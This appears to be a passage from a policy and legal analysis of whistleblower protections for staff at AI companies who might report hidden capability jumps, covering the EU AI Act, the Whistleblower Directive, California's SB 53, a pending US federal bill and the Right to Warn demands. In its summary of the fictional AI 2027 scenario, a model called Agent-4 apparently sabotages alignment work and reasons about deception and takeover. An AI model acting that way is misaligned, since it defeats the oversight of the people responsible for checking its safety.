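Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical case that helps compare these rules. A company trains a model that outperforms its competitors. Its tests show that users could get the model to carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that employees think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. In 2025, Bullock and Arnold doubted that American law would protect an employee who told the government.

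An employee in Dublin could now tell the AI Office that the company had failed to reduce a systemic risk, as Article 55 requires. An employee in London could also report a danger to health or safety, since an attack on infrastructure might cut off a hospital's electricity. In California, damage in the tens of millions is far below SB 53's threshold, so a safety tester would have to argue that an attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or that the company had broken its own published framework. SB 53 would not protect an outside evaluator, whatever the damage.

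### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would close some of these gaps. Senator Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover current and former employees of AI companies and their independent contractors.

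They could report security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, AI-related violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for decades, and that courts have not required a danger to be catastrophic before an employee may report it. Bullock and Arnold caution that the bill would probably not cover highly speculative fears about the future.

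The bill would greatly improve protection for people who want to report a dangerous capability jump. An engineer who thought her company was handling a new hacking ability carelessly would not have to work in safety, predict $1 billion in damage or find a law the company had broken. But the bill would not protect someone who objected only to the secrecy, because a company that had secured the model and dealt with the danger properly would not have committed a violation, however large the jump it hid.

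The bill also seems unlikely to protect reports to the AI Office. It protects information given to the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General, to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", or to a member or committee of Congress. An American court would probably interpret the quoted phrase as referring to American agencies. In *Small v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held that "any court" in a firearms law meant only courts in the United States. A lawyer might still argue that the AI Office qualifies because it is a regulatory agency in the ordinary sense.

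Grassley's press release, carried by Capitol Releases, lists reinstatement, back pay and compensation as remedies. According to Legal 500, employees would have six years to bring a claim, but the bill offers no financial rewards. A company could not use a contract to waive these rights.

Sayidali and colleagues still see three gaps. The bill would not penalise a company merely for making staff sign an unlawful confidentiality agreement, although Congress's audit office found that such agreements discourage people from reporting even when they are unenforceable. It would not cover unpaid testers, and it does not expressly list cancelling equity as retaliation. SB 53 already does better on the first gap, at least for the staff it covers, because it forbids developers from even entering into a contract that prevents a protected report.

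Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say that this version extends protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered independent contractors. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House of Representatives passed its defence bill, but that a Senate vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

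The defence bill remained the most likely route for the whistleblower protections. At the end of November, legislators were still arguing over what to add to it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If they leave the protections out and do not pass them separately, the whistleblower bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and have promised more oversight of AI companies, which might help.

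Federal legislation could also weaken protection in California. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a draft federal package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft includes its own whistleblower protections, but if Congress passed the package without those protections, staff in California might lose the state safety rules whose violation they can now report. Representative Lori Trahan, who helped draft the package, has since been working on a version that would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau and colleagues.

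### The route through the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, protects whistleblowers and sometimes pays them. AIWI says that US staff who report to the AI Office might also qualify for SEC protection if their information shows that their company materially misled shareholders. They have to report to the SEC separately, and reporting to the AI Office does not automatically disqualify them.

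In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the SEC programme, protect only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who wrote only to the AI Office and then lost her job could not gain that protection by contacting the SEC afterwards. An employee who wants it should therefore report to the SEC before writing to the AI Office, or at the same time.

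A hidden capability jump is an unusual subject for a securities case because it is usually good news, but people who sell shares too cheaply can also be victims of fraud. Sayidali and colleagues point out that AI staff often depend on sales organised by their company to cash in their shares. If a company arranged such a sale while hiding a breakthrough that would have raised the price, the employees who sold might have been misled. A simpler case would be a company that told investors it had tested its models for dangerous capabilities when it had not.

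The SEC also has a rule, 21F-17, against agreements that stop people from contacting it. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the SEC can penalise a company for imposing such an agreement even if nobody was silenced, and one case ended in an $18 million penalty. The rule protects only communication with the SEC, so an agreement could comply with it and still forbid staff to contact the AI Office.

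### Company promises that apply everywhere

Developers can promise not to retaliate against staff wherever they work. Measure 8.3 of the EU Code of Practice's safety chapter encourages this. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year, making the policy easy to find, and not retaliating against anyone who gives competent authorities information about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

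The Code's wording is broader than the Directive's because it covers information about risks as well as breaches, and it is not limited to people with EU contracts. An engineer in San Francisco who told the AI Office about a dangerous but lawful jump in capabilities would fit it well. But it does not apply to Meta, which declined to sign the Code.

However, she could not easily enforce it in court. The Code presents non-retaliation as an example of good practice, and the AI Office, not the employee, checks whether signatories follow it. If a signatory dismissed her, the office could treat this as evidence of poor risk management and question the company about it. This gives the company a reason not to retaliate, but it would not get her job back.

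Companies have also made their own promises. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, the year of the dispute over its exit agreements. In version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from the same year, Anthropic promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy and protection from retaliation. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. AIWI campaigns for other developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. Publication helps because employees can read the policy before deciding whether to report, without attracting attention by asking the company's lawyers for a copy.

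A policy that covers only internal reports is of little use to someone who wants to contact the AI Office. Employees should check whether the policy allows reports to government authorities, including foreign ones. They should also keep a dated copy, since the company can change the policy. American courts sometimes treat a written employment policy as part of the contract, but companies often state in the policy that it isn't.

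SB 53 can make some of these promises more binding. The law requires large developers to comply with their published frontier AI frameworks, so if a framework includes a non-retaliation promise, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The company can still remove the promise, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and explain the reason for it. A promise that covered reports to any competent authority, including the AI Office, would give Californian staff some indirect legal support for a report that state law does not otherwise protect.

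## What forecasters of near-term AGI have asked for

People who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years have asked for two things relevant to hidden jumps in capability. They want companies to announce major new capabilities while a model is still in development, and they want staff to be free to warn about dangers even when the company has broken no law. The EU scheme does not require these announcements, and it protects warnings only if they concern a breach of the law. It comes close to what these forecasters asked for on some other points, such as anonymity.

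Many of the demands come from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI for two years and now directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. He defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Members of his group disagree about when it will arrive. Their median estimates for an earlier milestone, the full automation of coding, range from 2027 to 2030, according to the group's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026).

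### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost hope that the company would handle AGI responsibly. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a podcast episode from later that year, he says his exit papers contained a secret clause forbidding him to disparage the company, backed by a threat to take away shares he had already earned. He refused to sign. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* values the shares at roughly $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth.

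The agreement also forbade people to acknowledge that it existed, so the public learned of it only after someone refused to sign it. Vox published an investigation on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not cancel any former employee's vested shares, and Kokotajlo kept his. OpenAI then promised to drop the clause and to release former staff from it, except those whose agreements bound both sides. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

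He had revealed nothing about OpenAI's models, and the confidentiality agreement he signed on joining still bound him. A non-disparagement agreement stops people from criticising a company, even with public facts, whereas a confidentiality agreement stops them from revealing what the company has kept private. An employee who wanted to report a capability jump would mainly have to worry about confidentiality, so OpenAI's concession would have helped her little.

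### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter. Six of them signed anonymously. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) ask AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid risk-related criticism, or punish it by interfering with benefits that people have already earned.
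2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

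William Saunders, one of the signatories, explains how these would work in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. Staff could report either kind through the anonymous process if it was relevant to their concern. They could discuss only the second kind in public, unless the process had failed. He wants concerns to reach the board and the outside bodies at the same time, so that the company cannot suppress them. The independent organisation could then say publicly that it had received several concerns about an issue, without giving details.

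In his example of a failed process, a company promises to respond within 30 days and doesn't. The employee then talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as possible.

The principles are least clear about whether staff may disclose that a model's capabilities have jumped. By Saunders's definition, a startling test result is probably not a trade secret, because it does not tell a competitor how to build the model, but a description of a new scaffold would be one. Staff could therefore announce that a model had passed a certain test but not how the company had achieved it. A company would probably object that competitors and investors could act on the result alone.

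### Four transparency proposals

In October 2024, Kokotajlo published a plan with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticised SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed that September. The two men disagreed about the bill but agreed that the public knew too little about what AI companies were building. Their article, Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), makes four proposals, which could be laws or voluntary commitments:

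- companies tell the public when they first observe a novel and major capability;
- they publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow;
- they publish their safety cases, the arguments for why their models won't cause a catastrophe, with redactions where necessary;
- the law protects whistleblowers.

The first proposal would apply to models still in development. A company would have to disclose only that it had reached the capability, and could keep the method secret. It could make the announcement through the US government's AI Safety Institute, which would not have to name the company. Because the duty depends on what the AI can do, it could cover a better scaffold or a speed-up in research as well as a new model. The EU's notification duty would miss the scaffold and the speed-up because it depends on computing power.

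The weak point is that Ball and Kokotajlo would use the company's own safety plan to decide what counts as a major capability. Mythos Preview fell short of Anthropic's threshold for automated research, so under that threshold the company would have had nothing to announce. The rule would also give companies a reason to set vague or distant thresholds. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, likes the proposals but doubts that companies would consistently follow them in good faith. He also wants compulsory third-party testing.

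Ball and Kokotajlo suggest starting with the whistleblower protections in the final version of SB 1047, which would have covered staff who reported extreme risks or violations of the law. California's SB 53 later included similar but narrower protections.

The disclosure and whistleblower proposals would reinforce each other. If the law required companies to disclose major capabilities, hiding one would be illegal, so even a whistleblower law limited to illegal conduct would protect someone who reported it. In the EU, adding this duty to the AI Act would bring reports of many hidden capability jumps under the Whistleblower Directive without amending it.

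### The leak in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, describes how a whistleblower might reveal a hidden AI system. Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as a forecast and not as advice. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

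AI 2027 describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, is using a model called Agent-3 internally by May 2027. Its contract with the Pentagon requires security clearances for anyone who works on its models, and the company sidelines or fires some people who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might blow the whistle. OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the British government doesn't learn about models used only inside the company.

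In September, the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-3, which helps test it, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage that work. Tools for inspecting the model also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. Alignment researchers circulate an internal memo explaining why this is concerning.

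In October, a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. The public learns that Agent-4 exists, that evaluations show it has extreme abilities in bioweapons and persuasion, and that it could automate most white-collar jobs. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the alignment team. European leaders accuse the United States of creating rogue AGI and demand a pause. The government and the company set up an Oversight Committee, and the worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

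The story then has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it keeps racing. The leak brings more people into the decision but doesn't settle it.

An employee with the same memo today could send it to the AI Office instead of a newspaper. Whether the AI Act covered Agent-4 would depend on the model's origins. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3, and in July OpenBrain releases a smaller model called Agent-3-mini. If all three came from one pre-training run and OpenBrain sold the small one in the EU, the Commission would treat them as the same model, and OpenBrain would breach the Act if it failed to assess the risk described in the memo. Otherwise, the company could argue that the Act didn't cover Agent-4 because it was a purely internal model.

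Former staff can use the AI Office's tool, but those dismissed in May would know nothing about a model that appeared in September.

### What the forecasters asked for later

In April 2025, Kokotajlo called for further disclosure in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He wants chief executives to promise publicly not to develop AGI in secret. Under his proposal, once a company's models reached certain benchmark scores, it would publish the best results of its internal systems and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still used internally. Staff could publicly criticise the company's safety case without asking for approval first.

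Later proposals rely less on individual employees. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (2025), a guest post for the AI Futures Project, recommends a joint committee of Congress that could subpoena laboratory leaders and demand confidential information. A subpoena can compel people to disclose what they would never volunteer, but the committee, like the AI Office, would have to know what to ask for.

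In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040 by having governments slow research, force laboratories to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. In Lawfare's podcast about the plan, the presenter describes its vision of "tremendous transparency" about AI research between the United States and China. An agreement to publish all AI research would leave insiders far fewer capability jumps to reveal.

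A month later, in *How to pace the US frontier*, Kokotajlo's colleagues considered how the US government could check that companies kept to limits on their use of computing power. They think interviews with legally protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh, but they would prefer outside auditors with about as much access as a privileged employee. They also suggest that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only once at least nine months have passed since it finished training. The public would then probably get each model before the company used it for research, the reverse of the usual order.

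Other groups now include whistleblower protection in broader plans. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that Congress legislate on both whistleblower protection and transparency about automated AI research, which is the kind of capability jump that the AI Act handles worst. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) says that staff at frontier companies should be able to report risks to public safety or national security without fear.

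### The argument for a right to report danger

The case for these demands begins with Kokotajlo's prediction, in *Training AGI in Secret*, that the leaders of an AGI project will hide it for some months because they fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown. He guessed in 2025 that companies typically announced a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first existed. METR's two-month average for early 2026 suggests the gap has been shorter since.

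Even a short delay can hide a lot if research speeds up:

hidden progress = length of the delay × speed of progress

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's use of AI makes its overall progress about five times faster by June 2027. At that speed, a two-month delay would hide ten months of progress at the ordinary rate, and a nine-month delay would hide almost four years. One of the main disagreements between these forecasters and their critics is whether a fivefold speed-up is realistic.

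Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for judging whether the latest system is safe. He thinks companies will divide staff into closed groups to protect secrets and will need fewer researchers as AI takes over the work. Anthropic's widespread internal use of Mythos Preview doesn't fit this prediction well, but a company that wanted to hide a model would probably not use it so widely.

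Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also saw a divide between people inside and outside leading AI companies. She told a US Senate subcommittee that she would focus on topics the two groups discussed differently (Toner 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*).

The *Right to Warn* letter says that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worry its signatories "are not yet regulated". This argument was strong in June 2024 but is weaker in the EU now, because much of what the signatories would call dangerous would also breach Article 55 of the AI Act. The remaining gaps are mainly dangers that a company has handled lawfully, internal models that the Act may not cover, and secrecy itself.

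Outsiders most need an insider to report a jump in capabilities when few people know about it, but that is also when a report is least likely and easiest to trace. This may be why the later proposals depend more on auditors and compulsory publication.

### Objections and replies

An employee who reports a capability might also reveal methods that competitors or hostile governments could use. The usual reply is that people can disclose a capability without disclosing how the company achieved it. But knowing that something is possible can encourage competitors to try it. Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. In *Training AGI in Secret*, he says he now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway, and expects the Chinese government to learn of the milestones through spying. He compares this with the Manhattan Project,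 which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

The comparison works better for governments than for smaller American competitors, which have no intelligence agencies and might learn a great deal from an announcement. The objection is much weaker against a confidential report to the AI Office, which competitors would not see.

Insiders can sincerely raise false alarms. The leaked memo in *AI 2027* rests on circumstantial evidence, and executives at the fictional AI company OpenBrain can reasonably say that its warning signs might be false positives. The researchers are right in the story, but a leak about a harmless anomaly could have caused much the same backlash.

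The Right to Warn signatories want to reduce the risk of false alarms by sending concerns first to people with relevant expertise. That seems a good solution if the experts have enough time and access to check a claim. After a mistaken report to a regulator, the company has to explain itself, but a mistaken newspaper story can do it lasting damage. The risk of false alarms is therefore a stronger reason to provide confidential channels than to keep employees silent.

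Whistleblower channels could weaken trust inside companies. If any colleague might report a test result, managers may show it to fewer people, and researchers may stop writing frank memos about their worries. This would harm safety work and reduce the number of possible whistleblowers. The signatories accept that staff should use an adequate anonymous process before going public. Saunders adds that if staff can discuss small problems openly, the company avoids a cover-up that becomes a bigger story than the problem. He also thinks trust is a poor way to relate to any corporation.

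The reply is only partly convincing. A company that already encourages open criticism loses little, but one that doesn't may respond by restricting information further. However, companies have other reasons to restrict it, such as fear of theft, and would probably do so even without a whistleblower law.

People who expect AI to advance or spread slowly may think that ordinary reporting duties are enough. If a company's internal model is two months ahead of its released models and research continues at its usual pace, a Model Report submitted at release will leave officials only slightly out of date. On this view, insiders may never need special rights to report what they know.

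Ball partly agrees. He thinks some of the risks are overblown, mostly because institutions adopt new technology more slowly than people expect, but he still helped write the four proposals. Similarly, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that experts disagree on whether and when AGI will arrive, and recommend whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to increase transparency. Their reasoning doesn't depend on rapid progress, because a company's ordinary reports are useful only if they are true, and employees can say when they aren't. Slower progress weakens the case for announcing capabilities in development much more than the case for confidential reports.

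In *The open letter a disappointing focus on legalities over critical issues*, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, calls legal protection necessary but wishes the signatories had said more about the dangers themselves. The criticism is fair, since the letter describes the dangers only in general terms. But confidentiality agreements prevented the signatories from giving the details that would have made their warnings more useful.

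### The demands compared with the EU scheme

In 2025 the AI Futures Project described the EU's Code of Practice as "surprisingly thoughtful" in the title of a post. The table compares the EU's whistleblower rules with the demands of the Right to Warn signatories and, in the last row, with Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal.

| Point | What the forecasters asked for | What the EU provides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
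| Reportable subject | Any risk-related concern | Protection for reports of breaches, including reasonable mistakes | Partly met |
| Recipient | The board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | The AI Office and national authorities, but no independent organisation | Partly met |
| Anonymity | A verifiably anonymous process | An anonymous inbox that allows follow-up questions | Met, but outsiders cannot verify it |
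| Non-disparagement terms | No agreements against risk-related criticism | Such terms cannot block a protected report | Partly met |
| Right to go public | Protection once other processes have failed | Protection under certain conditions, for breaches only | Partly met |
| Reach outside the EU | The same rights for all staff of the company | The AI Office accepts reports from anywhere, but EU law protects mainly people who work in the EU | Mostly unmet |
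| Capabilities in development | Public disclosure when the company first observes them | No such duty | Unmet |

In one respect the EU provides more than the signatories requested. They asked companies for commitments, which a company can withdraw, whereas an employee in Dublin has rights that a court can enforce, and the AI Office can demand documents from her employer. Kokotajlo predicts in *Training AGI in Secret* that an AGI project would bring in the White House early, so that the president would regard any later whistleblower as a traitor. If he is right, American authorities could be poor recipients for a warning, while a European regulator would not be among those keeping the secret. For an employee in San Francisco, however, reporting to a foreign authority might look even more like treason, and it could be a crime if the government had classified the information.

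The Directive does little about non-disparagement terms, as Kokotajlo's own case shows. He refused to sign an agreement because he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, and he reported no breach. If he had worked in Dublin under the current rules and OpenAI had cancelled his shares for refusing, the Directive would not have helped him, because the cancellation would not have been retaliation for a protected report. He might have had a claim under ordinary contract or employment law.

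Company policies partly fill this gap. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index checks whether companies have made clear that their agreements don't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. AIWI reports that in the January 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0. These scores measure what companies have said, so they can't show how a company would treat somebody who told the AI Office about a model the company wanted to keep secret.

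## How and when a report could become public

Officials at the AI Office must keep most of what they receive confidential, so the public might learn about a reported capability jump only through an enforcement decision months later, or never. The Directive also protects some people who go to the press, but most of them must first report to an authority and wait three to six months. On recent trends, the length of task that the best AI models can complete might double or even quadruple in that time.

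The AI Office can order a company to reduce a risk without the public knowing about it. But legislators, other governments and independent researchers can't respond to a jump in capabilities they haven't heard about.

### What the AI Office must keep confidential

Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain while applying the Act. Recital 167 lists what this confidentiality should protect, including trade secrets, other confidential business information, national security and the integrity of legal proceedings. A separate duty of professional secrecy in the EU treaties binds Commission officials even after they leave their jobs. An official who learned of a hidden model through the whistleblower channel therefore could not lawfully describe it to a journalist.

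*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) treats this as part of the Act's design, in which more sensitive information goes to a smaller audience. The public gets only a summary of the training content, which need not cover what the model can do.

An unannounced jump in capability would usually count as confidential business information. Companies may also apply that category too broadly. According to an article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), firms can obstruct the Act's transparency rules by claiming that basic facts about how a system works are trade secrets.

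The European Commission has some ways to resist such claims. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs its formal proceedings against model providers, lets it make a company justify each confidentiality claim and disregard any claim the company fails to justify. The Commission can also disclose confidential information if there is an overriding interest in doing so, but it must first give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision and disclose the information at least a week later. The regulation does not make clear whether this power covers disclosure to the public or only to others involved in the case.

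Journalists could also request documents from the Commission under the EU's 2001 access-to-documents regulation, which is open to people living in the EU. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In competition cases, EU courts have let the Commission presume such harm for whole investigation files, and it would probably claim the same presumption for files under the AI Act. A journalist who had never heard of a hidden model would also struggle to know what to request.

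The company under investigation can see much more of the case file than the public can. Once the Commission has sent it preliminary findings, the company can see redacted versions of the documents they mention. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, but they are not allowed to pass on what they read. Under the implementing regulation, people who voluntarily supply documents for a case agree to this access.

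This rule is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's promise, described by AIWI, to share identifying information only with the whistleblower's consent. The rule may not apply to most tips, because it covers information obtained for proceedings that the Commission has opened, and a tip will usually arrive earlier. The office could also treat a tip as a lead and formally request the same documents from the company. Still, a chart that only five people have seen could identify the whistleblower who sends it, so they have reason to ask first, through the inbox, who might eventually read it.

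### How a tip could surface indirectly

The substance of a tip is probably most likely to reach the public through formal proceedings. The Commission often announces cases under its other digital laws. For example, Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images appeared there. But anyone using X could already see that harm. If the Commission opened a case about a model hidden from the public, it could name the company and the relevant articles of the Act without disclosing what the model could do.

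A final decision might reveal more, but it could take a long time. The company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the Commission generally has five years after a breach to impose a fine. The Commission can also ask companies which parts of a decision they consider secret, and they would probably name the test results. If a company challenges a fine, the case goes to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, as Mishcon de Reya notes. The court's judgment might describe the facts publicly.

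*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the power to restrict a model's availability. Such an order would be hard to hide because customers would notice. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only an initial finding that the company has broken the Act. A company that had to cancel a launch would have to give its customers some explanation, but an order about a model used only internally could stay secret for much longer.

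The AI Office's scientific panel can issue what the Act calls a qualified alert even if nobody has broken a rule. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Article 51 conditions for having systemic risk. A large capability jump could justify an alert on either ground. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

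The scientific panel sends an alert privately to the AI Office, through a secure interface. But the office must inform the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, before it uses its formal powers in response. Dozens of experts and officials from 27 governments might then know that something was wrong, which would make a leak more likely. Nothing seems to oblige the office to show the panel a whistleblower's report, so an employee who wants the panel to see it may need to say so.

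The AI Office could also use tips from insiders to make its general briefings more accurate, though it probably could not say which laboratory had made an advance. On 16 November 2026, according to Uuk, the office gave the Act's Advisory Forum an overview of developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The forum includes people from companies and civil society groups.

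### When the Directive protects people who go to the press

An employee who doesn't want to rely on these indirect routes might talk to a newspaper. Under Article 15 of the Directive, in the European Union's consolidated text, a public disclosure can qualify for protection in any of these situations:

- she has already made an external report, and no appropriate action followed within the deadline;
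- she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest";
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that an external report would carry a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success, for instance because someone might destroy evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

In each case, the whistleblower's information must concern a breach, and she may publish only what she reasonably believes is necessary to reveal it. She could probably tell a newspaper that her company, without assessing the risk, had given staff a model able to break into hospital networks, but she would have no good reason to explain how the company had trained it.

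Relying on the deadline is legally riskier than it looks. In the other two situations, the employee needs only reasonable grounds for her belief. If she relies on the deadline, the authority must actually have failed to take appropriate action. According to the Directive's recitals, objective criteria should decide whether it did (European Union, 2019), and even closing a case as clearly minor can count as appropriate action. Suppose the AI Office tells her after three months that it has raised the matter with the company and cannot say more. If the office is investigating thoroughly, she could lose her protection by going to the press, and the confidentiality rules make it hard for her to find out whether it is.

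It is also unclear whether a report to the AI Office starts the waiting period for public disclosure. Article 15 refers to external reports under the Directive's third chapter, which covers national authorities. Since the Directive otherwise treats reports to EU bodies like external reports, a court would probably count the report, but no court appears to have decided this. An employee who might later want to go public could reduce the doubt by sending the same report to a national authority on the same day.

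The exception for a risk of retaliation could be very broad, since almost any report carries some risk. A company would argue that the AI Office's anonymous inbox removes that risk. This argument is reasonable if hundreds of people use the model, but weak if only five people have seen the result, since the company could then guess who reported it. Collusion is unlikely at the AI Office but might occur at a national authority whose government was secretly testing the model.

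An employee might also argue that a report would be pointless because the AI Office may lack power over internal models. But if the Act does not cover a model, there may be no breach to disclose.

National laws can make public disclosure harder. Koivula and Koch say that each member state has implemented it differently, often with restrictions that make it a last resort. The Directive allows national rules to be more generous to whistleblowers than its own, but not stricter, so some of these restrictions may be unlawful. An employee would still have to win that argument in court, possibly after losing her job.

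A few countries may offer more protection, because Article 15 leaves in place national freedom-of-expression systems that protect people who speak directly to the press. Sweden's is the best known, but its ban on reprisals mainly helps public employees, so it would do little for staff at a private AI company.

### Whether a capability jump is an imminent danger

An employee going straight to the press would most likely rely on the exception for imminent or manifest danger. The danger must come from the breach, so a large jump in capability alone is not enough. The wording is otherwise fairly broad. It is enough that the breach *may* constitute a danger, and the danger can be manifest without being imminent. The Directive gives "a risk of irreversible damage" as an example.

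One reason to include some capability jumps is that they could lead to harms the EU already takes seriously. Help Net Security reports that the Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to address risks including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Some of these harms would be irreversible. For example, a company cannot recall a model once thieves have copied it. A model can also cause harm without being on sale, as the summer's break-ins during tests showed.

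A company would reply that a capability is not yet a danger. A model that can help design a virus hurts no one until somebody gets access to it, gets around its safeguards and makes the virus. AI developers already sell models with dangerous capabilities, relying on safeguards to prevent misuse. If every such capability counted as an imminent danger, the exception would cover most serious breaches of Article 55, and few employees would have to go to a regulator first. A court might also ask why a confidential warning was not enough, given that the Commission can order urgent measures.

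The company's argument seems stronger for most hidden jumps in capability, but it fails in some cases. Three months is clearly too long to wait if a company plans to release an untested model on Friday and an internal trial suggests that the model can help novices make a pathogen. Weak security around a model with exceptional hacking abilities is also a good case for disclosure, because someone could steal it at any time.

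A speed-up in the company's own research is a much weaker case. It could be more dangerous in the long run, but the employee would have to persuade a judge that it threatened the public through a series of events that had not yet happened. If she believes the danger is urgent, she could send the AI Office a report marked urgent and go to the press if nothing happens within days. Having tried the AI Office first would make it easier to argue that going public was necessary.

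### A report followed by date

Suppose an engineer in Dublin learns that her company has given its staff a far stronger version of a model already on sale in the EU, without assessing the new risks. She sees no immediate danger and no special risk of retaliation. On Monday 1 March 2027, she reports this through the AI Office's tool and sends a copy to a national authority. The dates below follow the deadlines Pingen gives for the tool and assume the office confirms receipt on the last permitted day.

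| Day | Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The engineer sends her report |
| 9 | 10 March | Last day for the office to confirm receipt |
| 18 | 19 March | Last day for the office to say whether it is competent |
| 92 | 1 June | Three months after the report |
| 101 | 10 June | Three months after the confirmation |
| 102 | 11 June | First safe day for public disclosure if the three-month limit applies |
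| 184 | 1 September | Six months after the report |
| 193 | 10 September | Six months after the confirmation |
| 194 | 11 September | First safe day for public disclosure if the six-month limit applies |

For internal reports, the Directive sets a three-month period that starts with the acknowledgement. It doesn't name a starting day for external reports, so the table counts each deadline in two ways. If the period starts with the report itself, she could go public on 2 June or 2 September, but waiting nine more days would avoid the uncertainty.

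The six-month limit could easily apply. The recitals allow it where the subject is complex enough to need a long investigation, and the AI Office might have to evaluate the model to check her claim. She may not learn which limit applies until the first three months are nearly over.

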